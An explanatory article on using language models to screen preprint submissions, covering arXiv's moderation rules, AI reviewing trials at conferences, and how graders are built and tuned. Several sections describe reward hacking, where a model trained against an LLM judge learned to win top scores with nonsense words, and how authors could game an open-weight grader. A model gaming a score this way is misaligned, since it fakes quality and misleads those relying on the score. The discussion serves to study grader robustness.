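# Language models as automated reviewers for preprints, and how authors can game their scores

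## Why preprint servers might let a language model screen papers

A preprint is a research paper that its authors post publicly before or without peer review. Preprint servers are websites that host these papers. The physicist Paul Ginsparg built one of the oldest, arXiv (pronounced "archive"), in 1991. It covers physics, mathematics, computer science and several neighbouring fields, and had received 2,980,812 submissions by 12 March 2026, according to its *Monthly Submissions* page.

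Volunteers check each submission to a preprint server before it appears. Submissions now arrive faster than the volunteers can handle them, and one proposed remedy is to give part of the check to a language model. A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next word, which enables it to summarise a document, answer questions about it or criticise it. Authors would have an obvious reason to find out how to get a favourable verdict, and if they did, the server might no longer be able to rely on the model.

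### What moderators check

The volunteers' check is called moderation, and it is lighter than peer review. arXiv's moderators, who hold the highest degree in their field, look at a paper after the author submits it and before the server announces it. They decide whether it is of scholarly interest, meets ordinary standards of form and language, and is in the right subject category. They may decline work that lacks originality or contains plagiarised or falsified material, as well as course projects, research proposals and news. They do not referee papers as a journal's specialist reviewers do, by examining the methods and argument, writing reports and often asking for changes. arXiv's moderators give the author no feedback, and their approval does not certify that a result is correct.

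Ginsparg described the filter to Singh (2025), an ethnographer of scientific work, as "career review". An experienced moderator looks quickly at a paper for signs that its author knows the field's literature and methods. A paper claiming that Einstein was wrong fails if its author seems unaware of why physicists find that improbable. Moderators used to skim ten to fifteen abstracts a day. The method took little effort because they could infer something about the work from the writing, since someone who could write a competent abstract in a subfield had usually spent years there.

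Language models removed that link. Ginsparg told Singh that on a hiking trip, his son asked a chatbot how to publicise a new theory of the universe. In under five minutes, with no technical content from the user, the chatbot produced an abstract, a full paper with figures and references, and instructions for submitting it to arXiv. It also advised registering with an institutional email address, because arXiv treated affiliation as a mark of credibility. Papers made like this can look reasonable in the abstract and in any single paragraph. A reader has to follow the logic to notice that steps are missing, or that the conclusion never returns to the claims of the introduction. Ginsparg suspected that good prose, which reviewers half-consciously take as a sign of good work, might now be a sign of bad work.

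This is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. Moderators used fluent prose as a stand-in for what they cared about but had no time to inspect, and it was reliable only while it was hard to fake. Any replacement for the one-look check, including a language model, will also measure a stand-in, and authors will have reasons to target it too.

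### The growth in submissions and arXiv's response

arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, the server's own announcement of its latest limits. The first doubling took eight years and the second took two. Most of the recent growth came in the final year, since the figure for September 2025, which was itself a record, was about 26,000. Submissions in the category for artificial intelligence grew more than sixfold between 2024 and 2026, as Avasthi (2026) noted in an essay critical of arXiv's policy.

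At 40,363 papers a month, arXiv receives about 1,350 a day. If a moderator skims ten to fifteen abstracts a day, reading the abstracts alone would take 90 to 135 people working every day, and a language model can make an abstract presentable more easily than any other part of a paper. The September 2026 papers also generated almost 9,000 support tickets, roughly one for every four or five submissions. arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier (2026) that rejection rates have climbed and that the number of papers held back for a closer look has climbed even faster. SocArXiv, a smaller server for social science, also rejected a much higher share of submissions in 2025 than in 2024, while accepting 20% more papers. Its volunteers have no technical means of identifying machine-written submissions.

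arXiv answered with a series of rules. The first, which *Attention Authors* (2025) announced on 31 October 2025, applied to the computer science section and to two kinds of paper: review articles, which survey existing work, and position papers, which argue for an opinion. Authors may now submit these only after a journal or conference has accepted them through peer review. arXiv's reasoning, which commenters quoted in a thread that the user dw64 (2025) opened on the discussion site Hacker News, was that hundreds of review articles were arriving every month and that most were "little more than annotated bibliographies".

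The rule matched the complaint, but it covers only a small part of the machine-written text on the server. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (2026) ran two independent detectors of machine-written text over arXiv papers and sorted the papers into reviews and non-reviews. Reviews contained a higher proportion of machine-written text, but non-reviews are so much more numerous that they account for the vast majority of the machine-written manuscripts. A paper's type is therefore a poor guide to how its author wrote it. The finding does not show how much bad work gets through, because detectors make mistakes and machine-written prose may report sound research.

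In January 2026 arXiv stopped accepting an academic email address as sufficient qualification for new authors and began requiring an endorsement from an established author. On 14 May Thomas Dietterich, who chaired the computer science section, announced that authors would face a one-year ban if a submission contained "incontrovertible evidence" that they had not checked a model's output. 404 Media, a technology news site, reported his examples: references to papers that do not exist, and remarks that the model had left in the text, such as a note to replace illustrative data with real numbers. According to Maruccia (2026), moderators must first verify the evidence, and authors can appeal before the ban becomes final. After the ban, arXiv may require a returning author's papers to pass peer review elsewhere first. Sigurðsson said that this restriction typically ends after three such papers.

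The ban depends on authors being careless, because an author who reads the draft once can delete the stray remarks. Invented references should be easier to catch, since anyone can look a reference up, but most get through. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) examined 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv's moderators had rejected with the help of automated tools. These manuscripts contained a disproportionate number of invented references, which suggests that papers with such references tend to have other faults that moderators notice. The study still estimated that 78.8% of non-existent citations passed moderation and appeared on the site. Moderators don't set out to audit reference lists, so the figure is weak evidence of how well they do their job, but it does show how many invented references can get through when nobody has time to check them. Specialists in research integrity welcomed the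 ban but warned that arXiv might find it impossible to enforce at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026).

arXiv introduced its broadest rule on 1 October 2026. Each submitter may now send up to two new papers per calendar month, in any category, and have up to three submissions active at once. Moderators had previously limited heavy submitters at their own discretion. Dietterich, by then chair of arXiv's editorial advisory council, said in a statement reported by Gault (2026) that a relatively small proportion of authors were sending many low-quality papers and taking up a disproportionate share of moderators' time, which delayed other people's papers by days or weeks. A cap deals well with that group but does much less about newcomers who send one or two papers each, and a year earlier Ginsparg had identified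 new submitters as the main source of the surge. It also restricts productive researchers whose work is sound. Avasthi objected that arXiv had limited the flow of science to what its volunteers had time to handle, and pointed out that rejected papers count towards the limit.

Boboris called the cap a "stopgap" that would give arXiv time to improve its moderation tools. All of these rules rely on the type of paper, the author's standing, traces of careless editing, or the number of submissions, rather than on the research itself. A language model is attractive because moderators lack the time to read, and it can read a whole paper in seconds and cheaply.

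arXiv already runs an algorithm that flags suspect papers, and Ginsparg has been prototyping filters based on the density of a text, its pattern of common words, the slide-like bullet structures typical of chatbots and traces of machine translation. He intends these filters to pick out papers that deserve a closer human look. They measure features of the prose, whereas a language model could in principle also assess the argument. Sigurðsson's experience suggests some caution about any such tool. He told CERN Courier that the hard part is testing tools and putting them into production when they have a "short useful lifetime", because AI systems change and users react to whatever arXiv does.

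### The proposal and a reply to it

The idea of using a language model to sort papers came up in dw64's thread on 1 November 2025, the day after arXiv announced the rule on review articles. A commenter called GMoromisato suspected that language models are better at telling novel papers from junk than at writing novel papers, and thought that if so, the solution was obvious. But GMoromisato ended the comment with a reminder that every complex problem has a simple solution that is wrong.

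Under the proposal, a preprint server would screen submissions, passing some and holding or refusing the rest. A language model, the grader, would read each paper and return a score or a verdict. Models already write reviews for some conferences, but a preprint server would need only the verdict.

GMoromisato offered no evidence for the suspicion, but it is reasonable because recognising a good answer is often easier than producing one. A model can detect that a cited work does not exist, or that the conclusion never addresses the claim in the abstract, without being able to do the research itself. Novelty is harder to judge because that requires knowing what others have already done and whether the difference matters. Another commenter doubted the premise and held that sorting novel work from junk is the harder task.

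A user called thatguysaguy made a different objection, which would hold even if the premise were true. They wrote that checking by language model tends to break under "quite small optimization pressure", meaning once somebody starts adjusting the text to raise the score. As evidence, the commenter described training a fairly weak model to improve an unnamed quality of its writing, with one of the previous generation's leading models as the judge. The weak model learned to get the top score by producing a few nonsense words.

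The method was reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and score. The learner writes many texts, the judge gives each one a number, and the procedure makes the learner more likely to write texts like those that scored above average. In the simplest version, each text *y* pushes the learner's internal numbers in the direction

(*s*(*y*) − *b*) × ∇ log *p*(*y*)

where *s*(*y*) is the judge's score, *b* is the average score and *p*(*y*) is the probability that the learner writes *y*. The symbol ∇ stands for a gradient, the list of rates at which a quantity changes when each of the numbers behind it changes slightly. The gradient in this expression belongs to the learner. The judge contributes only its score, so if nonsense words happen to score well, the procedure will reinforce them as readily as it would reinforce better writing.

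Researchers call this outcome "reward hacking", meaning that the score rises but the quality it is meant to measure does not. The commenter said they had tried to prevent it.

The commenter also stressed having had no way to compute gradients through the judge. Doing so requires the judge's weights, the numerical parameters, often billions of them, that are set in training and determine how a model turns an input into an output. An attacker with the weights can work out which small changes to a text would raise its score the most. The nonsense words were found with only black-box access, which means being able to submit inputs and see outputs but not the weights or anything else inside the model.

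The commenter therefore predicted that if arXiv used an open model as its reviewer, authors could trivially earn the maximum score by inserting a few grammatical mistakes. An open model here means an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download and run. Authors could test drafts against their own copy of the grader in private, as often as a home or rented computer allowed, and could also compute gradients. With a closed grader, an author who could learn the verdict only by submitting would get at most 24 tries a year from one account under the present cap.

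The story may not deserve much weight, because it is a few sentences from a pseudonymous commenter who named no models and gave no scores or count of training steps. The set-up also differs from a preprint server's in ways that could make gaming the score harder or easier. The weak model could write anything that scored well, while an author wants to preserve the content of a particular paper. But a moderator who glanced at a submission would notice nonsense words and probably forgive a few grammatical slips, especially from someone writing in a second language, so the edit in the prediction would be harder to catch than the one in the story. Nothing in the story shows that such slips would change a grader's score.

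Still, someone could test the prediction by changing only the wording of real papers, not the methods, data or results, and comparing the grader's scores before and after. Large gains from a few careless-looking edits would support the commenter's prediction. If scores rose only after a long search for edits that worked, or only when the research itself improved, the prediction would be wrong, and a server would have better grounds for trying a screen.

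## Choosing what the model may decide

A preprint server can use a language model without letting it reject papers. In roughly increasing order of consequence, the model could send authors private comments, run checks that have a verifiable answer, pick out papers for a moderator to read, publish a quality score, or refuse papers outright. An author gains nothing by fooling a model that only gives advice, but a great deal by fooling one that can refuse a paper. Who can notice the model's mistakes also depends on the job.

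Most real examples come from machine learning conferences and journals, which face the same surge in submissions as preprint servers. In *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is*, Jessica Hullman (2026) reported that the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) used to receive 500 submissions about every 60 days and now receives 500 every 19 days.

### Private feedback

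In January 2026 the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) let authors send drafts to Google's Paper Assistant Tool before the submission deadline. The tool commented on about 4,500 papers in under two weeks, usually within half an hour of receiving each one, and only the authors saw the comments. NeurIPS, another large machine learning conference, later offered the same tool and also kept it out of the review process.

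Authors have no reason to game a tool like this, because only they see its comments. Its mistakes also do little harm, because the author knows the paper better than anyone and can usually tell a misreading from a real gap. *When AI Whispered to Thousands of Papers* describes a randomised field experiment in which a team led by Binglu Wang and Yian Yin sent AI-generated comments on more than 31,000 arXiv preprints to their authors.

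The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) gave reviewers private feedback instead. In 2025, its feedback agent, built on a language model, suggested improvements to their reviews, and they were free to ignore the suggestions. The study covered more than 20,000 reviews, and 27% of the reviewers who received suggestions revised their reviews. The revised reviews were longer and, in a blinded comparison, more informative, according to a summary in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026). ACL Rolling Review's *Using the REVAS review assistant tool in the ARR-May cycle* describes a similar tool for computational linguistics and warns that a flagged review is "not necessarily truly at fault".

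Private feedback does little to help an overloaded moderator, though. It may improve papers whose authors care about them, but someone who submits machine-written papers without reading them is unlikely to read the feedback either.

### Checks with a verifiable answer

Publishers automated some checks long before language models. *AI and the Future of Academic Peer Review* (Porsdam Mann, Aboy and colleagues) lists plagiarism detectors, a program called statcheck that finds errors in reported statistics, and the GRIM test, which checks whether a reported average is arithmetically possible. If 20 people each answer a question with a whole number, their average must be a multiple of 1/20, or 0.05, so a paper that reports 3.47 contains an error. The inventors of the GRIM test found impossible averages in about half of the psychology articles they tested.

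A language model with a search tool can extend this approach to cases that older programs handled badly, such as references in inconsistent formats. To pass the check, an author has to replace an invented reference with a real one, which achieves most of the check's purpose. The author could still cite a real paper that does not support the claim, and a simple lookup would miss that. If the model wrongly reports a reference as missing, the author can send a link and a moderator can settle the matter in a minute. Most non-existent citations currently get past arXiv's moderators, so this is also the job where help is most clearly needed.

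Checks are easier to game when they rely on what authors say about their own work. In 2024, NeurIPS tested a model that helped authors with the conference's checklist of good research practice. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) describes the model as helpful but gameable. A model can easily see that an author's answer about, say, how the experiments were run is plausible, but it is much harder to tell from the paper alone whether the answer is true.

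### Sorting papers for human attention

arXiv's existing flagging algorithm already does a version of this job. ICLR used language models to screen papers before review in 2026, and Baumann and colleagues complain that conferences rarely disclose such screening.

People are much more likely to notice when a sorting model holds a sound paper than when it passes a bad one. A moderator reads the held paper and releases it after some delay, but no moderator takes a closer look at a paper the model passes, so that mistake surfaces only if a reader complains. An author who games the model therefore avoids that scrutiny, and the server has no record that anything went wrong.

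The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) ran the largest trial of a model as an adviser to the people making decisions. For its 2026 conference, a system built on OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote one clearly labelled review for each of the 22,977 papers that entered full review, alongside at least two human reviews. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system finished in less than a day and cost under $1 per paper. It went through each paper five times, once each for story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It could run short programs to test mathematics and code, and search the web for earlier work. It then drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it.

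The AI reviews contained no scores or recommendations, and AAAI told its reviewers that humans alone would decide which papers went forward. Authors therefore had no AI score to inflate, although a favourable AI review might still have influenced the people deciding. Of the committee members who answered a survey, 13.8% said the AI review had changed their evaluation of the paper and 55.6% said it had not.

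The survey drew 5,834 responses from authors and committee members, who rated human and AI reviews on a scale from −2 to 2. The AI reviews did better on six of nine criteria. Their largest lead, 0.67 points, was in identifying technical errors. They were rated worse for overemphasising minor issues (by 0.38 points) and for making technical errors of their own (by 0.22). Among committee members, 46.6% agreed that the AI review had found problems a human would have had difficulty catching, and 49.4% agreed that it had missed points a human would probably have caught. Responding was voluntary, so the figures may not be representative. Authors liked the AI reviews more than committee members did, which suggests that the reviews were more useful for improving a paper than for deciding about it.

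The most frequent complaint in written comments was that the AI reviews judged novelty and significance poorly. This weakens the case for GMoromisato's idea of having a model pick out the novel papers. But a model might still be able to spot papers that contribute nothing, since that takes less precise judgment than ranking serious conference papers by novelty.

### Whether an adviser stays an adviser

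Moderators with too little time might start treating a model's flag as a verdict. Evidence from ICML suggests that rules alone will not prevent this. At the 2026 conference, Kim and colleagues randomly assigned some papers and reviewers to one of two policies. One banned language models entirely, and the other let reviewers use them to understand a paper or polish their own prose, but not to judge the paper. In a later survey, 22.5% of the reviewers under the ban said they had used a model anyway, and 36.5% of those under the looser policy reported at least one forbidden use. These reviewers often blamed their workload or uncertainty about what was allowed.

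Acceptance rates were almost the same under the two policies, at about 27%. This is only weak evidence that reviewers' use of models is harmless, because so many reviewers ignored the rules that the two groups' behavior differed less than their policies did.

NeurIPS designed its own 2026 experiment around a tool that records what reviewers do. Both the reviewers and the authors whose papers are included have consented. For each paper, a reviewer is randomly assigned to work without help, with a language model and little guidance, or with a model and more structured guidance. NeurIPS logs every exchange with the model. Area chairs, the senior researchers who oversee the reviews, assess each review without knowing its condition. The comparison could show whether structured guidance produces better reviews than an open-ended chat. NeurIPS has not yet published results.

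EMNLP, a conference on language processing, is comparing several AI reviewing systems. Authors see the AI reviews only after they have finished responding to their human reviewers. The University of Texas at Austin's *Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Peer Reviews at EMNLP 2026* (2026) says that the study will measure how useful and accurate the reviews are, and that taking part does not affect decisions. Authors therefore have no reason to game the systems, but the study also cannot show how AI advice changes a decision. Its results are not out yet.

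### Public scores and refusals

Oded Rechavi, a molecular biologist at Tel Aviv University, built QED, a tool that comments on biology papers. His team then used it to produce a public measure of quality, the QED Score, which rates the originality and validity of a preprint's findings without considering who wrote it or where they work. The team scored 57,455 papers posted between May 2025 and April 2026 on bioRxiv, the main preprint server for biology, and identified the top 1%, according to The Scientist. openRxiv, the organisation that runs bioRxiv, has piloted the QED tool.

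To validate the QED Score, the team looked at almost 3,000 preprints that had since appeared in journals and found that those with higher scores tended to be in higher-ranking journals. They then paired high-scoring papers from low-ranking journals with low-scoring papers from high-ranking journals. Experts who did not know where the papers had appeared picked the higher-scoring paper 75% of the time.

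Guessing would have produced 50%, so the score carries information that journal rank misses. But the pairs were extreme cases, so the result is weak evidence about papers in the middle. The team also scored papers written before authors had a QED Score to aim for. Authors who know about the score may write differently, and they can upload drafts to the free feedback tool and revise before they post.

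Rechavi hopes that the score will help committees that decide on jobs, promotions and grants, which usually ignore preprints until a journal publishes them. Pedro Beltrao, a biologist at ETH Zürich, accepts that scientists need stand-ins for quality because nobody can read everything, but thinks a single number should not be used to evaluate careers. Readers who use scores to decide what to read are also unlikely to correct a score that is too low, because they will rarely open the paper.

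Mistakes matter even more if the model can refuse papers. An author who games the model gets a paper onto the server, and a wrongly refused paper may never be read by anyone but its author. At arXiv, the refusal would also use up half of the author's monthly submission allowance.

An untuned model may also accept almost every paper. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) describes giving six OpenAI models 137 papers from a 2017 computational linguistics conference, along with the conference's reviewer guidelines. Four models accepted nearly all the papers, and the other two, o3 and GPT-5, accepted about two thirds. The conference had accepted fewer than a quarter. All six models are now old. A server could compensate for a lenient model by raising the pass mark, but only if the model gives better papers higher scores.

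The organisers of a planned journal for AI alignment research intend to introduce automatic refusals gradually. At first, their model will only alert editors to significant problems that they can check, such as a mathematical mistake visible in a paragraph or two. If it proves accurate, the journal may automatically return flagged papers with an explanation before an editor sees them. Authors could then resubmit by affirming that they had considered the criticism and fixed whatever was valid. A false alarm would delay a paper but could not keep it out, although a dishonest author could make the affirmation falsely and resubmit.

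### Feedback and gatekeeping

Tan (2026), in *AI-assisted Reviewing is Necessary and Should be Open*, argues that current review often confuses two separate goals, improving a paper and deciding whether to accept it. Overloaded reviewers make more random decisions, which gives weak papers a better chance and so encourages more of them. Tan thinks only AI can make review precise enough to stop this cycle, but would still keep humans in charge of acceptance. Every paper has limitations, so a list of them cannot justify rejection, and accepting only the most robust work might exclude ideas whose importance is not yet obvious.

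Tan's own tool, OpenAIReview, illustrates why the two goals might need different software. Tan compared it on four papers with Refine, a commercial service that had made 52 comments about specific errors. The most thorough version of OpenAIReview made 247 comments, about 62 per paper, and matched 44% of Refine's. A version that made 68 comments matched 25%. The more thorough version caught more problems, which suits an author who can discard the useless comments. A moderator who had to check whether any of 62 comments identified a fatal error would save little time compared with reading the paper.

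Better reviews don't necessarily lead to better decisions. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, compared AI reviews with 134 human ones from a service that pays its reviewers well. A second AI model preferred the AI review every time. Three former journal editors compared ten pairs and preferred the AI review 87% of the time, according to Times Higher Education's *AI article review ‘better than humans at their best’*. The editors' verdict deserves more weight than the model's, although ten pairs is a small sample. But both were judging the reviews, so the results don't show whether AI would make better decisions about what to publish. Turner (2026), in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, reads the study as a limited demonstration that AI can do the reviewer's work of improving papers, and holds that an accountable editor must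 still decide what to publish.

King and Worthington suggest that journals could skip routine human reviews. An author would run the journal's official review prompt through an AI model, then submit the paper with the resulting review and a reply to it. The editor would decide on the paper, perhaps with help from a new AI review that uses private prompts. Authors could revise against the official prompt as often as they liked, but they could not test their revisions against the private prompts as directly.

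### Certificates of soundness

In *What's next for machine learning peer review?*, Bryan Wilder, a machine learning researcher who has overseen reviews at NeurIPS, proposes automating part of the gatekeeping. Wilder thinks language models already assess soundness better than the average reviewer at a machine learning conference, because they are better at catching errors in proofs, mistakes in code and departures from standard experimental practice. Each research community could write down its requirements, and a model would certify the papers that met them. This would partly answer Tan's point about limitations, since the community would decide in advance which limitations were disqualifying.

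Wilder would treat judgments of importance separately. He worries that if a few models decided what was interesting, everyone would write to suit those models, whereas the randomness of human review at least gives unusual ideas a chance. He proposes that readers choose among many competing recommendation feeds, each trained on the preferences of a particular researcher or group. Baumann and colleagues found some support for his worry, because AI reviews of the same paper resembled one another more closely than human reviews did. They go further than Wilder and conclude that today's systems should not write reviews at all.

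TMLR is already deploying an AI reviewer to assess soundness, and *PaperCritic* (2026) describes models trained for that task alone. The training rewards precision (the share of a model's criticisms that are correct and substantial) and coverage (the share of known valid criticisms that the model finds). A server would need to weigh these differently depending on what the model decides, because low precision would lead a model that rejects papers to turn away sound ones, while low coverage would lead a model that certifies papers to approve unsound ones.

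Biswas and colleagues measured something close to coverage. They had a language model insert errors into accepted papers, producing 783 altered versions, and checked whether the AAAI system's reviews identified them. The system found 64% of all the errors and 76% of the correctness errors. A single prompt found 61% of the correctness errors. If AAAI had certified every paper in which the system missed the planted correctness error, it would have certified about a quarter of the papers with such errors. Newer models may well do better, and planted errors may be easier or harder to find than natural ones.

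A preprint server could use a soundness model to hold papers rather than certify them, and hold a paper only when the model identifies a specific error that a moderator can confirm. Volunteer moderators would lose some time checking false criticisms, but a missed error would leave readers no worse off than they are now. If the server issued certificates, readers who trusted them might stop looking for errors the model had missed.

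## Building and tuning the grader, with and without its weights

A grader needs a program that turns the PDF into text, a prompt that tells the model what to judge, a way to get a score from the answer, and a rule that turns the score into a decision. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, varied several of these on submissions to ICLR 2025, whose human scores are public. Most of their experiments used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, on 232 papers covering the full range of scores. Current models would probably do better, but a builder has to make the same choices with any model.

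### Preparing the paper and the prompt

A PDF records where characters sit on a page, so a converter has to work out the reading order and rebuild the tables and equations. Huang and Zhou's converter failed on 13 of the 232 papers, and they used the abstracts of those instead. They also deleted captions, citations, reference lists and appendices, and cut any text past 30,000 characters. This removes clutter, but it also prevents the grader from judging the deleted material. A preprint server that wants to catch invented references has to keep the reference list, and an author whose weakest proof is in an appendix benefits if the cleaning step drops appendices.

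Sending only the title and abstract is the cheapest option, and it predicts human scores surprisingly well. Huang and Zhou measured this with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists put the papers in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. Averaged over five ways of scoring, the correlation was 0.33 for abstracts and 0.18 for model-written summaries of the full papers. They did not test the full text. In *NAIPv2*, Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict ICLR scores and found that adding the introduction to the title and abstract lowered the correlation from 0.43 to 0.32.

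Screening preprints is a different task from predicting reviewers' scores, though. A screen that read only abstracts would repeat the moderators' old shortcut, which recently stopped working.

The rubric is the part of the prompt that gives the criteria and the scale. Huang and Zhou prompted the model to act as an experienced ICLR reviewer, consider novelty, soundness, clarity and significance, and give two or three sentences of reasoning followed by a score from 1 to 10. All three human reviewers had given one paper a 1. The model's review, based on the abstract, described the approach as novel and the methodology as apparently sound, and scored the paper 7.

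A longer prompt may reduce this leniency. Tyser, Segev and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Driven Review Systems*, added the conference's review form, its guidelines and statistics on the previous year's scores, so that the model had some idea of a normal score. But a builder can't rely on wording to remove every bias. In *Style over Substance?* (2026), language models reviewed the same papers rewritten in different styles, and changing the reviewer prompt did not alter the direction or statistical significance of any style effect.

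### Getting a score

The simplest method is to ask the model for a number. GPT-4o-mini put 97% of its scores between 6 and 8 and used only five different values, so 87 of the 232 papers tied for first place.

Another method is to show the model two papers and ask which is better. Huang and Zhou turned the answers into ratings with the Elo system from chess. If papers A and B have ratings *R*<sub>A</sub> and *R*<sub>B</sub>, the expected result for A is

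*E*<sub>A</sub> = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*<sub>B</sub> − *R*<sub>A</sub>)/400))

and after the comparison A's rating changes by 32 × (*S*<sub>A</sub> − *E*<sub>A</sub>), where *S*<sub>A</sub> is 1 for a win, ½ for a tie and 0 for a loss. Between equally rated papers, the winner gains 16 points and the loser drops 16. A win over a much stronger paper earns nearly 32.

Comparisons avoid the crowding, but they ordered the papers no better than direct scores did (0.41 against 0.42). They also cost more, and a paper's rating depends partly on which papers it happens to be compared with. When Huang and Zhou rated all 11,513 scored ICLR submissions with 15 and then 25 comparisons per paper, the two sets of ratings correlated at only 0.81. A preprint server would also need a standing pool of reference papers, because submissions arrive continuously.

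A builder could also count the model's criticisms instead of asking it for a judgment. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) paired papers from lower-quality and higher-quality groups and found that a reviewer built on GPT-5.5 made more comments on the weaker paper 83% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A score based on this count might be harder to inflate with confident prose, but a vague paper that makes few definite claims gives the model less to criticize.

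Models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can give the same paper different scores. Averaging five direct scores per paper raised Huang and Zhou's correlation from 0.40 to 0.48, which beat Elo at the same number of calls. But averaging doesn't remove errors that recur on every run. If a confident phrase adds half a point on average, it will still add half a point to the average of five runs, and an author comparing drafts will see the gain more clearly because there is less noise.

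### Setting the pass mark

Human reviewers had scored 60% of the 232 papers below 6. With a pass mark of 6, direct scoring identified only 4.3% of those papers, while Elo identified 66.4%. Most of the difference arose because Huang and Zhou had rescaled the Elo ratings to run from 1 to 10, whereas nearly all the direct scores were above the pass mark.

They then adjusted each method's pass mark so that it failed the same share of papers as the human reviewers had. On the full set of submissions, direct scoring needed a pass mark of 7.67. It then agreed with human verdicts slightly more than Elo did and used about a quarter as many calls, but agreement was very low for both. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.11 for direct scoring and 0.08 for Elo. Rejecting every paper would have matched the human scores more often than any of these graders did,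 so none of them could have screened papers unsupervised.

To set a pass mark this way, a server has to estimate what share of its submissions are bad. Conference figures don't help, because preprint moderation is much less selective. The share will also change. If authors learn to inflate their scores, a fixed pass mark will let more papers through. Always failing a set share, such as the lowest-scoring 5%, would keep the moderators' workload steady, but each paper lifted out of the bottom 5% by an inflated score would be replaced by one with an honest score.

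### Training a grader when the weights are available

Huang and Zhou also gave their direct-scoring prompt to two open-weight models. Llama 3.3 70B's scores did not correlate with the human scores, and gpt-oss-120b's had a correlation of 0.19. A preprint server that wants to run its own model may therefore need to train it, which it can do if it has the weights.

The most direct method is fine-tuning, which means continuing a model's training on examples of the task. The builder gives the model a paper, measures the probability it assigns to each word of a human review of that paper, and uses the gradient to adjust the weights so that those words become more probable. Idahl and Ahmadi (2025) did this in *OpenReviewer* with an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama. They collected 141,000 reviews of 36,000 submissions to ICLR and NeurIPS and kept about 79,000, mainly those whose reviewers had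 said they were confident. They used the earliest available version of each paper, since later versions often fix the problems the reviewers raised. Training took 34 hours on 64 data-centre GPUs.

This removed the leniency. On 400 new papers, OpenReviewer's average score was 5.4 out of 10, the same as the human average, while GPT-4o averaged 7.7. OpenReviewer was off by 0.96 points on average and GPT-4o by 2.34. But the human scores had a standard deviation of 1.2, and if they were roughly bell-shaped, a program that gave every paper 5.4 would also have been off by about 0.96 on average. So Idahl and Ahmadi's figures show that the model learned how harsh reviewers are, but not how well it can tell a good paper from a bad one.

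Reinforcement learning can reward a grader for getting individual papers right. Zeng, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *ReviewRL*, first fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on existing reviews. They then had it write several reviews of each paper, with related work from arXiv to consult, and rewarded each one. Leaving out a penalty for missing sections, the reward was essentially

½ exp(−(*s* − *ŝ*)² / 2σ²) + ½ *J*

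where *s* is the average human score, *ŝ* is the model's score, and σ sets how quickly the reward falls as the gap grows. A perfect score earns the full first half, a score that is off by σ earns 61% of it, and one that is off by 2σ earns 14%. *J* is 1 if a second language model prefers the new review to a reference review, and 0 otherwise.

On 472 papers from ICLR 2025, reinforcement learning raised the correlation between the model's scores and human scores from 0.34 to 0.63. Without fine-tuning first, the model learned to give nearly every paper about a 6, a safe guess because many human averages fall between 5 and 6. Removing the second model left a reward for the score alone, and the written reviews were then no better than after fine-tuning.

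Including *J* also exposes the grader to the problem that thatguysaguy described on Hacker News. The grader, now in the weak writer's place, may learn to write whatever the second model rates highly. Zeng and colleagues had a different model assess the finished reviews, which is a partial safeguard, but two language models may well rate the same kinds of writing highly.

Zhao and colleagues trained on comparisons instead, because a 6 in one field or year may not mean the same as a 6 in another. They grouped 24,276 ICLR submissions by topic and year and drew pairs from within each group. Their model, NAIPv2, gives each paper a number *y* and estimates the probability that paper *a* is better than paper *b* as

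*P*(*a* beats *b*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*y*<sub>*a*</sub> − *y*<sub>*b*</sub>))

Training raises the model's estimate of the probability that paper *a* is better than paper *b* when reviewers rated *a* higher, and lowers it when they preferred *b*. Once trained, the model can score a single paper without comparing it to another. Its scores had a correlation of 0.43 with reviewers' ratings, compared with 0.24 for a similar model trained directly on the ratings.

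Zhao and colleagues left out pairs of papers with almost equal ratings because the model would mostly learn noise from them. *From Isolated Scoring to Collaborative Ranking* (2026) applies the same filter, then uses reinforcement learning to reward the model for picking the better paper.

NAIPv2 takes little compute to train. Training on 10,000 pairs took about an hour on four GPUs, and Zhao and colleagues estimate it would take under six hours on a single gaming card. But the model outputs only a number. A moderator cannot confirm a specific error from a score of 0.31, and an author cannot respond to it, so the model is better suited to sorting submissions than to refusing them.

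Researchers write conference papers for human reviewers, so a grader can't learn from these training sets to discount a paper that someone has polished for a machine. Anyone who has the grader's weights can also compute the same gradients that the builder used, and that includes authors if the server publishes the weights.

### What the training target teaches

These graders learned from reviewers' scores, which are noisy. On a scale where 1 means no noise, Huang and Zhou estimated the reliability of a single ICLR reviewer's score at 0.33 and of a paper's average score, typically from four reviewers, at 0.66. Zhao and colleagues reduced the noise by giving more weight to confident reviewers, which raised their model's correlation from 0.39 to 0.43. Weighting does not remove tastes that reviewers share. If reviewers are half-consciously swayed by good prose, as Ginsparg suspected, a grader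 trained on their scores will reward good prose too.

Acceptance decisions add little information to reviewers' scores for training a grader. *Decoupling Scores and Text* (2026) reports that a simple cut-off on reviewers' ratings predicted about 91% of ICLR's decisions from 2021 to 2025. For borderline papers with conflicting ratings, prediction was barely better than chance. A grader trained on acceptance therefore learns a coarser version of the scores, plus arbitrary differences in how many papers a conference had room for that year.

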